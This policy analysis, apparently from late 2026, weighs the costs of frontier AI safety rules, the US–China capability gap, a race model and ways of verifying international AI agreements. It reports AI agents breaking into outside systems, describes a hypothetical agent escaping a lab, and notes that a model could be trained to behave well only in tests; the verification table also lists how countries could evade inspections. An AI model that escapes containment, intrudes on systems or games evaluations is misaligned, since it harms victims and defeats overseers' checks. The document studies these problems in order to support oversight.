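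To make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit, developers could pay into a common fund from which a regulator hires auditors, or a regulator could assign them, as Anthropic proposed in June. The EU already does something similar when the Commission appoints its own experts to test a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European organisations and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties otherwise rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used, which determines whether the strictest rules apply to it.

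## Do safety rules cost innovation or hand the lead to rivals?

A safety rule can hold back innovation by costing developers money, delaying their models or keeping new firms out of the market. It can also help developers in countries that have no such rule. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a rule can do a lot of harm in one of these ways and little in another. For example, a licence that took a day to obtain but cost €50 million would hardly slow Google, yet it would shut out most start-ups.

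### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares the cost of complying with the AI Act to the cost of building a large model. The organisation wanted stricter rules, and it estimated costs for the toughest version of the Act then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need an outside evaluation, technical documentation, a quality management system, and five extra staff paid San Francisco salaries for at least three months.

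| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.15 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Outside evaluation makes up about €410,000 of the cost for the largest model, or roughly one euro for every 4,900 invested in it.

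These figures are rough estimates from interviews and a few public sources. They leave out some costs, such as securing model weights against theft, and include the full price of chips that a developer can reuse. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of euros. If training cost €50 million, compliance would add about 2 per cent rather than 0.42 per cent.

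The Future Society also assumed that tests take only a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power. That looks optimistic for agents, because finding rare failures such as Anthropic's break-ins takes a great many test runs. But even if compliance cost 20 times the estimate, it would add only 1.4 per cent to the investment in the largest model.

Some estimates for the AI Act as a whole are much higher. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years, not counting lost investment. It started from the Commission's impact assessment, which estimated that a quality management system for one high-risk product would cost about €330,000.

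ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it "misleading" to count that system, because most companies making AI already had one. The think tank's forecast for 2025 cannot have come true, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The forecast also concerned products such as hiring software, so it is almost no use for estimating what frontier developers will pay.

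Both estimates depend on what companies would have done without the law. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spent on testing, documentation and outside evaluators before and after the EU's obligations began.

### What delay costs

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than testing does. If a model would earn €1 billion in the year before its successor replaces it, a three-month delay could cost the developer €250 million, more than 170 times the compliance bill for the largest model in the table. The developer would lose less if its rivals had to wait too, and customers would lose less if they could use a rival's model in the meantime.

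The frontier laws in the EU, California and New York require no approval before release, so a developer that tests during training may lose little time. Licensing would risk much longer delays, although a model that passes might wait only days. Heron, the hypothetical coding agent, needed 30,000 clean test jobs to meet a strict limit. If each job took an hour and the developer ran 1,000 at once, the test would take 30 hours. Retraining Heron after a failure could take months, but the regulator would then be delaying a model that had failed.

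Some delays add up over time. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Such a wait can slow every later generation, so three waits of 60 days could put a developer about six months behind where it would have been. A 60-day regulatory check of each finished model doesn't add up this way if the developer starts on the next model during the check. Every release would be 60 days late, however many came before it.

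To measure how long safety rules delay releases, a regulator would need to record when each model was ready, when its tests ended and when it went on sale. If the regulator didn't record when a model was ready, its developer could blame the law for a delay that its own engineers had caused.

### New firms and size thresholds

The Future Society estimates that compliance takes about 19 times as large a share of the investment in the smallest model as in the largest. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting smaller developers, but this gives firms just below the limit a reason not to grow.

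*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. An earlier draft used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021). The economists measured innovation by counting patents and found that the share of innovating firms fell sharply just below 50 employees.

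That pattern alone might only mean that firms of this size differ in other ways. So Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when demand in their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

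The lost patents were all for incremental improvements, not radical innovations, which the economists identified from later citations and the novelty of a patent's text. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to attempt something big enough to justify the cost. The wider evidence is mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite a cross-country study in which job protection reduced radical but not incremental innovation, and American evidence that job protection increased innovation.

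The 5.7 per cent figure describes the effect of labour law across an entire economy, so it can't be applied to frontier AI. AI developers would still have an incentive to stay below a regulatory threshold, though probably a weaker one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had already spent $10 billion on AI would need a licensed verifier once its revenue passed $5 billion. Even if the verifier and related work cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.4 per cent of revenue at the threshold, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid it.

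A computing-power threshold is easier to avoid because a developer can stop training just short of it. If developers are doing this, an unusual number of models should appear just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Chip shortages could produce a similar pattern in China, so the best evidence would come from developers with plenty of chips.

Critics of AI rules often point to the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018 to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including one-person app makers. Its effects on apps and investment are a reasonable warning about broad rules for everyone who uses AI, but a poor guide to the effects of a rule for about ten companies. Such a rule could still hurt start-ups indirectly if those companies raised their prices or restricted what customers may build.

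### Whether rules increase trust and adoption

If ministers are right that safety makes people more willing to use AI, a safety rule could bring frontier developers customers as well as costs. PECC's *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI* (2024) records a view from a seminar of officials, companies and researchers that uncertainty about data and liability was making business buyers cautious. This was an impression from people in the field, and it doesn't show how many more buyers a clear rule would bring.

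The seminar's report also cites a forecast that products and services for managing AI risks could be worth $276 billion by 2030, nearly 15 per cent of the AI market. Investors and campaigners presented this as an opportunity, but it would also be a cost to buyers, and 15 per cent is far more than The Future Society's 0.07 per cent. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the forecast covers computer security and much else that companies would buy without a safety law. But they suggest that what developers themselves spend is only part of the cost of making AI trustworthy.

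A country could test the claim about trust by certifying AI tools for hospitals in some regions a year before others. If hospitals with access to certified tools adopted AI faster than the others and had no more accidents, the rule would have helped both safety and innovation. If both groups adopted AI at the same rate, distrust probably had not been holding hospitals back.

### How far behind Chinese models are

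Estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to more than a year, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and calculates how long Chinese models have taken to match American scores. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, did much the same for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the two countries' best models across dozens of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and related skills, and compares open models with closed ones.

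Other sources compare scores without converting them into time. Caixin Global (2026) reports the gap that Stanford University's AI Index found between the top models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covers Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) describes an index that now relies mainly on private questions or hidden answers.

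| Source | Comparison | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models on a combined index, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best models across dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Barry | China's GLM-5.3, the best open model, and closed models on cyber skills | 6–7 months |
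| Caixin Global | Top models in Stanford's AI Index, April 2026 | 2.7% |
| The Business Times | Top scores on LiveBench, October 2026 | 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year |
| ITHome | Top scores on a mostly private index, October 2026 | 12 points (46 against 58) |

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash looks much closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. It scored 81.1 on LiveBench, against 83.4 for the best American model. A few weeks later, a version of it scored 32 on the mostly private index, against 58. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may exaggerate how close the model is to the frontier. The private index also gives more weight to practical work by agents, which may explain part of the difference.

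In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a user-rated ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's flagship by then. The ranking reflects which answers people prefer, which matters to a company choosing a chatbot but is little evidence of whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

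*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that even a gap in months depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in September, and the best American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April. The Chinese model is eight months behind if we count from January, when the best American score was just below its own, and five months behind if we count from April, when the best American score was higher. If we assume American scores rose steadily between January and April, the gap is nearly seven months.

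Analysts also disagree about where the gap is heading. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst wrote in October that it had reached a record low, which raised doubts about the value of US export controls. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months, citing limits on chip exports, China's less mature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

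The best current estimate of the lag in general ability is six to eight months, and several methods roughly agree on it. The percentages cannot show how long a slowdown would be safe, because closing the last 3 per cent could take a week or a year. A better estimate would require one evaluator to run the same private tests on the best models in both countries, including unreleased ones that developers already use internally.

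### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to explain why teams that all fear a disaster might still cut corners on safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster.

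A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In an example where μ and e both equal 1, teams A and B start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is. A can gain by cutting its level to 0.79. The cut raises A's chance of winning by about 0.01, and winning is worth 0.8 to A, so it gains about 0.008. But A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.005. A therefore makes the cut, and B reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

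With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. Five teams would each choose 0.2, which would make the chance of disaster 80 per cent. Two teams would both choose full safety if enmity fell to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues do not include regulation, but it is easy to add a law that sets a minimum safety level of 0.9.

| Rule | A's safety | B's safety | B's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
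|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Rule binds both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 10% |
| Rule binds only A, and B adjusts | 0.9 | 0.75 | 64% | 20% |
| Rule binds only A, and B does not adjust | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 43% |

A rule that binds only A still helps a great deal if B responds to it. Once B knows that A has to be careful, B can be more careful too and still win most of the time. A becomes less likely to win, but its chance of succeeding safely rises from 25 to 33 per cent. B's chance of succeeding safely rises to 48 per cent, slightly more than the 45 per cent it would get if the rule bound both teams. B would therefore prefer the rule to bind only A, which makes an agreement between them harder.

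One-sided restraint can also increase the danger. Suppose A chooses a safety level of 0.7 and B stays at 0.3 whatever A does. The chance of disaster is about 63 per cent. If a law raises A's safety level to 0.9, B wins more often and the chance of disaster rises to about 65 per cent. Whether a one-sided rule reduces the danger therefore depends on how careful the other side already is and how it reacts.

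If both teams in this model know how capable each of them is, the chance of disaster in the original example rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, because teams that are nearly level take the fewest precautions. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3 when e is 1, but 0.6 when e is 0.5. This supports people who want the United States to be further ahead before it slows down, but it also means that halving hostility could do as much good as doubling the lead.

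The percentages are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, but in 2026 agents from several companies broke into other organisations before any company had won. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, though a more reliable agent may be a better product. Developers' records could show whether they spend less time on safety tests when a rival is about to release an AI model, which would test the central idea.

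### Whether one country's restraint only moves the risk

Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped. The racing model partly supports him, since the number of teams and their hostility to one another depend on people's decisions, such as whether companies merge projects or share safety research. But a single developer cannot change those conditions.

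Opponents argue that if the United States holds back, the danger moves to China. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The argument assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and be no more careful than American ones.

It is doubtful that China would advance as quickly if American AI development slowed. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help, and estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. If Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, fewer new American models would leave them with less to learn from. It is harder to judge how careful Chinese developers would be.

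The claim also doesn't apply to harm that American AI agents are already doing, even if it is right about a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. If better containment had kept OpenAI's agent out of Medicare's portal, a Chinese agent would not have broken in instead.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China goes beyond what the evidence supports. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computing. Chinese researchers are also not leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

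The worry about China has some basis, since the US lead of six or seven months is short and public tests may miss a sudden advance. Still, someone who opposes a rule because of China should be able to say how large a lead would be enough for them to support it. A single two-month delay would leave the United States more than four months ahead even if China did not slow down, but repeated delays like those Amodei proposes could use up the whole lead within a few generations of models.

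The best evidence would be how fast Chinese models improve when American developers slow down. The pauses of 2026 provide little evidence because they lasted only weeks, while estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models can differ by several months. A longer American slowdown would provide better data, but the United States would have to take the risk that opponents of a slowdown want to avoid.

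## Could an international institution set and check the rules?

A government is more likely to restrain its own developers if it can check that rival countries are restraining theirs. An international institution could do the checking, or at least help governments do it. In September 2026 a group of leaders proposed exploring such an institution, but they did not say who would belong to it, what it could inspect or what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

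### The September call

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the UN on 21 September. The official text from the President of the Republic of Finland makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
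- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

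The third request is worded cautiously. Governments could spend years exploring an institution without creating one. "Enable verification" might mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only lending governments equipment and advice. An institution that convenes states can call a meeting about a dangerous model but cannot stop anyone from using it. The leaders also set no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times points out, so it is unclear what would trigger such a meeting.

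The official launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Three of them are foreign ministers, from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that by 28 October leaders of 11 more countries had endorsed the call, including France, Switzerland, Cyprus and Sierra Leone. That brought the total to 31 countries and the Commission. France was probably the most important addition, because Mistral, one of the few frontier developers outside the United States and China, is based there.

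Most of the countries behind the call use frontier AI but do not build it. Many analysts doubt that a global standards body would achieve much without American and Chinese support, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, with prison for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

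Spielkamp is right that regulators can use existing law sooner than a new treaty. But governments can pursue both, because the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act are mostly not the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty. European enforcement also wouldn't reach a model that a company trained and used entirely in China or the United States.

### The October meeting and two letters from scientists

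Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October to follow up the call. It covered cooperation on managing risks, trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. Singapore's newspapers and broadcasters reported that 22 countries and the Commission took part, while Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* put the number at 31 countries, which may be how many had endorsed the call by then. Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, took part while her country was dealing with a large cyberattack in which the attackers had most likely used AI, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*. The leaders created no institution, but experts from interested countries are to study how to make AI safer and what international mechanisms might help.

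Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made the most concrete proposal, a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, see what went wrong in practice, and only afterwards consider a wider framework. Wong argued that most knowledge about frontier safety comes from developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses.

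A voluntary pilot cannot make OpenAI or Google hand over their logs, but governments could still pool their own records of break-ins. The pilot should also record how many tasks people give these agents, because 50 break-ins in a million tasks would be far more worrying than 50 in a billion.

In their October letter, 400 scientists proposed a body that would set containment standards and publish incidents. It would fall between Wong's pilot and a full inspectorate. A containment standard might require a developer to test a model's hacking skills only on machines with no physical connection to the internet. An inspector could check this without judging how capable or well-behaved the model was. But the standard would do nothing about an agent like the one that entered Medicare's portal, which had internet access because its task required it.

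An earlier campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), launched on 22 September and urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. They wanted a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee both. They left governments to choose the prohibitions, a task that Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* called the hard part.

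Governments have not met that aim. By early December 2026, the September call, the Paris Call and the talks between the United States and China had not produced a binding list of prohibitions, and a treaty before the end of the year is very unlikely. The two main AI powers came closest to a red line before the campaign began, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not provide a way for either country to check the other's compliance.

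### Which existing institution to copy

The leaders behind the call have different models in mind. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would also prefer such an agency inside the UN. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a body for "technological stability".

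The IAEA's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its material, and inspectors weigh and sample it, seal containers and install cameras. This works fairly well because a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave physical traces. Advanced chips are similar in that they are expensive and only a few companies can make them, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in hours and leave the original in place.

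The nuclear comparison is also politically awkward. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same exemptions would leave out the two countries that build most frontier models. Inspections have also failed when a government was determined to cheat. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside sites that inspectors visited, and its full extent emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

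Aviation may be a better model for setting safety standards. Countries can refuse aircraft whose home government does not enforce the international minimum, so a government that wants its airlines to fly abroad has a strong reason to comply, even though no world aviation police exists. Frontier developers also want foreign customers, and the EU can already restrict a model's sale. But people can reach a model over the internet or download open weights, so a government can't exclude an unsafe model as reliably as it can turn away an aircraft.

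Wong cites aviation's reporting of near misses, which depends on protecting the people who report them. In the United States, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Investigators can also recover flight recorders after a crash, and airlines have an interest in learning about a fault before it brings down one of their own aircraft. AI developers share this interest, since one company's disaster would damage them all. But a developer usually holds the only complete log of what its agent did and has no general legal duty to let an outside investigator read it.

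The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has a lot of influence for a body with no treaty. Its members, which include the United States and China, agree on recommendations, send experts to review one another and publish a list of countries that fall short. Banks treat a listed country's transactions with more suspicion, so its businesses pay more to trade and its government wants to get off the list.

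A similar list for AI would need an equivalent of the banks, and access to chips could serve that purpose. Belfield proposes that countries without a certified system of frontier regulation should not be able to import advanced chips. This would put pressure on most countries, but not on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips. The countries that signed the September call have some influence over chip supply, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Using that influence against American developers would almost certainly start a trade dispute.

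Even the financial task force struggles to influence the United States, its most powerful member. In 2016 its reviewers criticised the country for letting people conceal that they own companies. Congress passed a law to address this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025. Peer pressure on the United States over frontier AI would probably work no faster, especially while the president regards global rules as a threat.

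A scientific panel needs less cooperation than any of these bodies, because it only has to gather evidence and explain it. The UN already has one. On the day of the September call, the panel published a brief on AI safety and loss of control, and António Guterres encouraged experts at frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But the panel depends on companies for much of its evidence, so what they agree to share will limit its reports.

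Governments do not have to give all these jobs to one organisation. Inspectors need a member state's permission to visit, so if the same organisation also published scientific findings, a state that disliked the findings could punish it by refusing inspections.

### How one country could check another

Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run above 10^26 operations and to have each resulting model tested before its developer uses it. Each country would have to declare its chips, data centres, training runs and test results. The table lists the evidence that could confirm each declaration and the main ways to defeat each check.

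| Declaration | Evidence that could confirm it | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of advanced chips | Manufacturers' sales records; spot checks of serial numbers | Use smuggled chips, secretly made ones or old stock that no record covers |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | Spread the work over many small sites |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips did; repeating samples of the training | Disguise training as other work, or do it at a closed military site |
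| Results of model tests | Independent tests on the same weights | Put a different model into use, or train the model to behave well only in tests |

Inspectors would start with the hardware, because a large training run at a single site uses enough power to be easy to find. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. But if the developer split the chips among ten sites, each would draw only 4 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary data centre. The training would be slower and more awkward, but a government that wanted to hide it might accept that.

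The inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing, since the same machines can train a model or answer customers' questions. They could compare the work a data centre could do with the jobs its owner reported. If the jobs accounted for only nine-tenths of those 100 days, the missing tenth would be enough to train a second model with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for its strictest rules. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as broken chips, but would have to show records of the repairs.

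Inspectors could check a declared training run by having the developer repeat parts of it. During training, the developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a fingerprint of each copy, a short code computed from the weights that does not reveal them. The inspectors would later choose some intervals at random, and the developer would repeat the training for those intervals in their presence. Each result should closely match the copy saved at the end of that interval. If the developer had lied about 5 per cent of the intervals, repeating 60 randomly chosen ones would catch at least one lie about 95 per cent of the time. In a run with 1,000 intervals, this would add 6 per cent to the computing required.

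Evaluators could also use fingerprints to confirm that the company was running the weights they had tested. They still would not know whether the model would behave the same way when unobserved, and they would learn very little from a test that had leaked beforehand.

Secrecy is a problem at every stage. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors copy the weights of its best model. A sealed computer could run agreed checks inside the data centre and report only whether the model had passed, but each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. Even companies from the same country find it difficult to agree on checks. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly reached an agreement earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, which cites The Information. Military sites would be even harder to inspect,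 and if the agreement exempted them, a government could move forbidden training there.

Undeclared chips would matter more as training became more efficient. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after two years a developer could match the original model with one-ninth of the computing, or about 3,200 chips for 100 days. The agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring in more companies and require more inspectors.

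Timing is another difference from nuclear inspection. A country usually needs weeks or months to turn nuclear material into a bomb, so inspectors can visit periodically and still raise the alarm. An AI agent can escape in minutes. OpenAI said in October that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, CNA reported. An inspector could check whether a model had internet access far more easily than what it would do with that access. But an engineer might open a connection the day after the inspection, so the agreement would need equipment that monitored traffic all the time.

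Verification is therefore realistic for very large training runs in declared commercial data centres, provided both governments allow access, but much less so for military work or small runs. A first agreement would be easier to check if it covered containment and incident reporting, since inspectors can examine a network and victims can often confirm a break-in. A limit on how capable models may become would require far more intrusive checks and give each country more to gain by cheating.

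### What governments can do without a new body

The United States and China have begun talking directly about AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange is expected around November. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to be more transparent with each other, according to KBC's *US and China discuss AI safety plan ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer compared the arrangement to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

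The channel could be valuable even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical coding agent, escaped from a laboratory in California and entered a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials would see an attack from America and might blame the US military. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent them from retaliating over an accident.

But Washington can only warn Beijing about an incident it knows about. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until about a week after the attack ended, and no federal law would have required the company to report it. Requiring developers to keep logs and report escapes quickly would make the channel more useful. The channel also depends on the other government answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot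 down a Chinese balloon.

The summit did not bring the two countries much closer on limits. The Center for AI Safety notes that neither government's announcement mentioned export controls on chips or the copying of American models through distillation, two of their main disputes. They also did not agree to slow development. During the visit Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Beginning with incidents is understandable, because neither country gives up an advantage by warning the other about an accident.

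Other governments have tried to involve the companies directly. Seven companies had joined the Paris Call when President Emmanuel Macron launched it on 9 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the call provides for evaluations covering malicious use and loss of control, with non-sensitive results going into a public directory. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Macron also secured promises to share alerts about serious incidents. Countries could start using the directory without a treaty. But the French announcement had no timetable or penalties, so a company could sign and then publish very little.

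Britain will have a chance to involve the missing powers when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc reported in September that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement there. Burnham has since offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. In November Britain agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DCNews reported that Støre likes the G7 and G20 because they are more focused than the UN. Another advantage of the G20 is that the United States, China, India and Japan are all members.

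The G20 has no power to bind its members and normally works by consensus, so the United States could block any text it opposed. A modest agreement would therefore have the best chance. Britain could ask members to adopt common incident categories, join Wong's pilot and name an official who answers urgent messages about AI at any hour. None of this would require the United States to accept a global regulator. China might find a G20 proposal easier to accept than one from a group of American allies, since its UN ambassador has complained about an "us-versus-them clique" in technology.

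Carney's idea could also begin at the G20. From 2011 to 2018 he chaired the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in London in 2009 after the banking crisis. The board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, which agree on standards and review one another's progress. It cannot force a country to act, but its members can act at home because they have legal power over their own banks. Few G20 countries have given any regulator comparable power over frontier developers, so most would have to pass national laws before a similar board for AI had much to coordinate.
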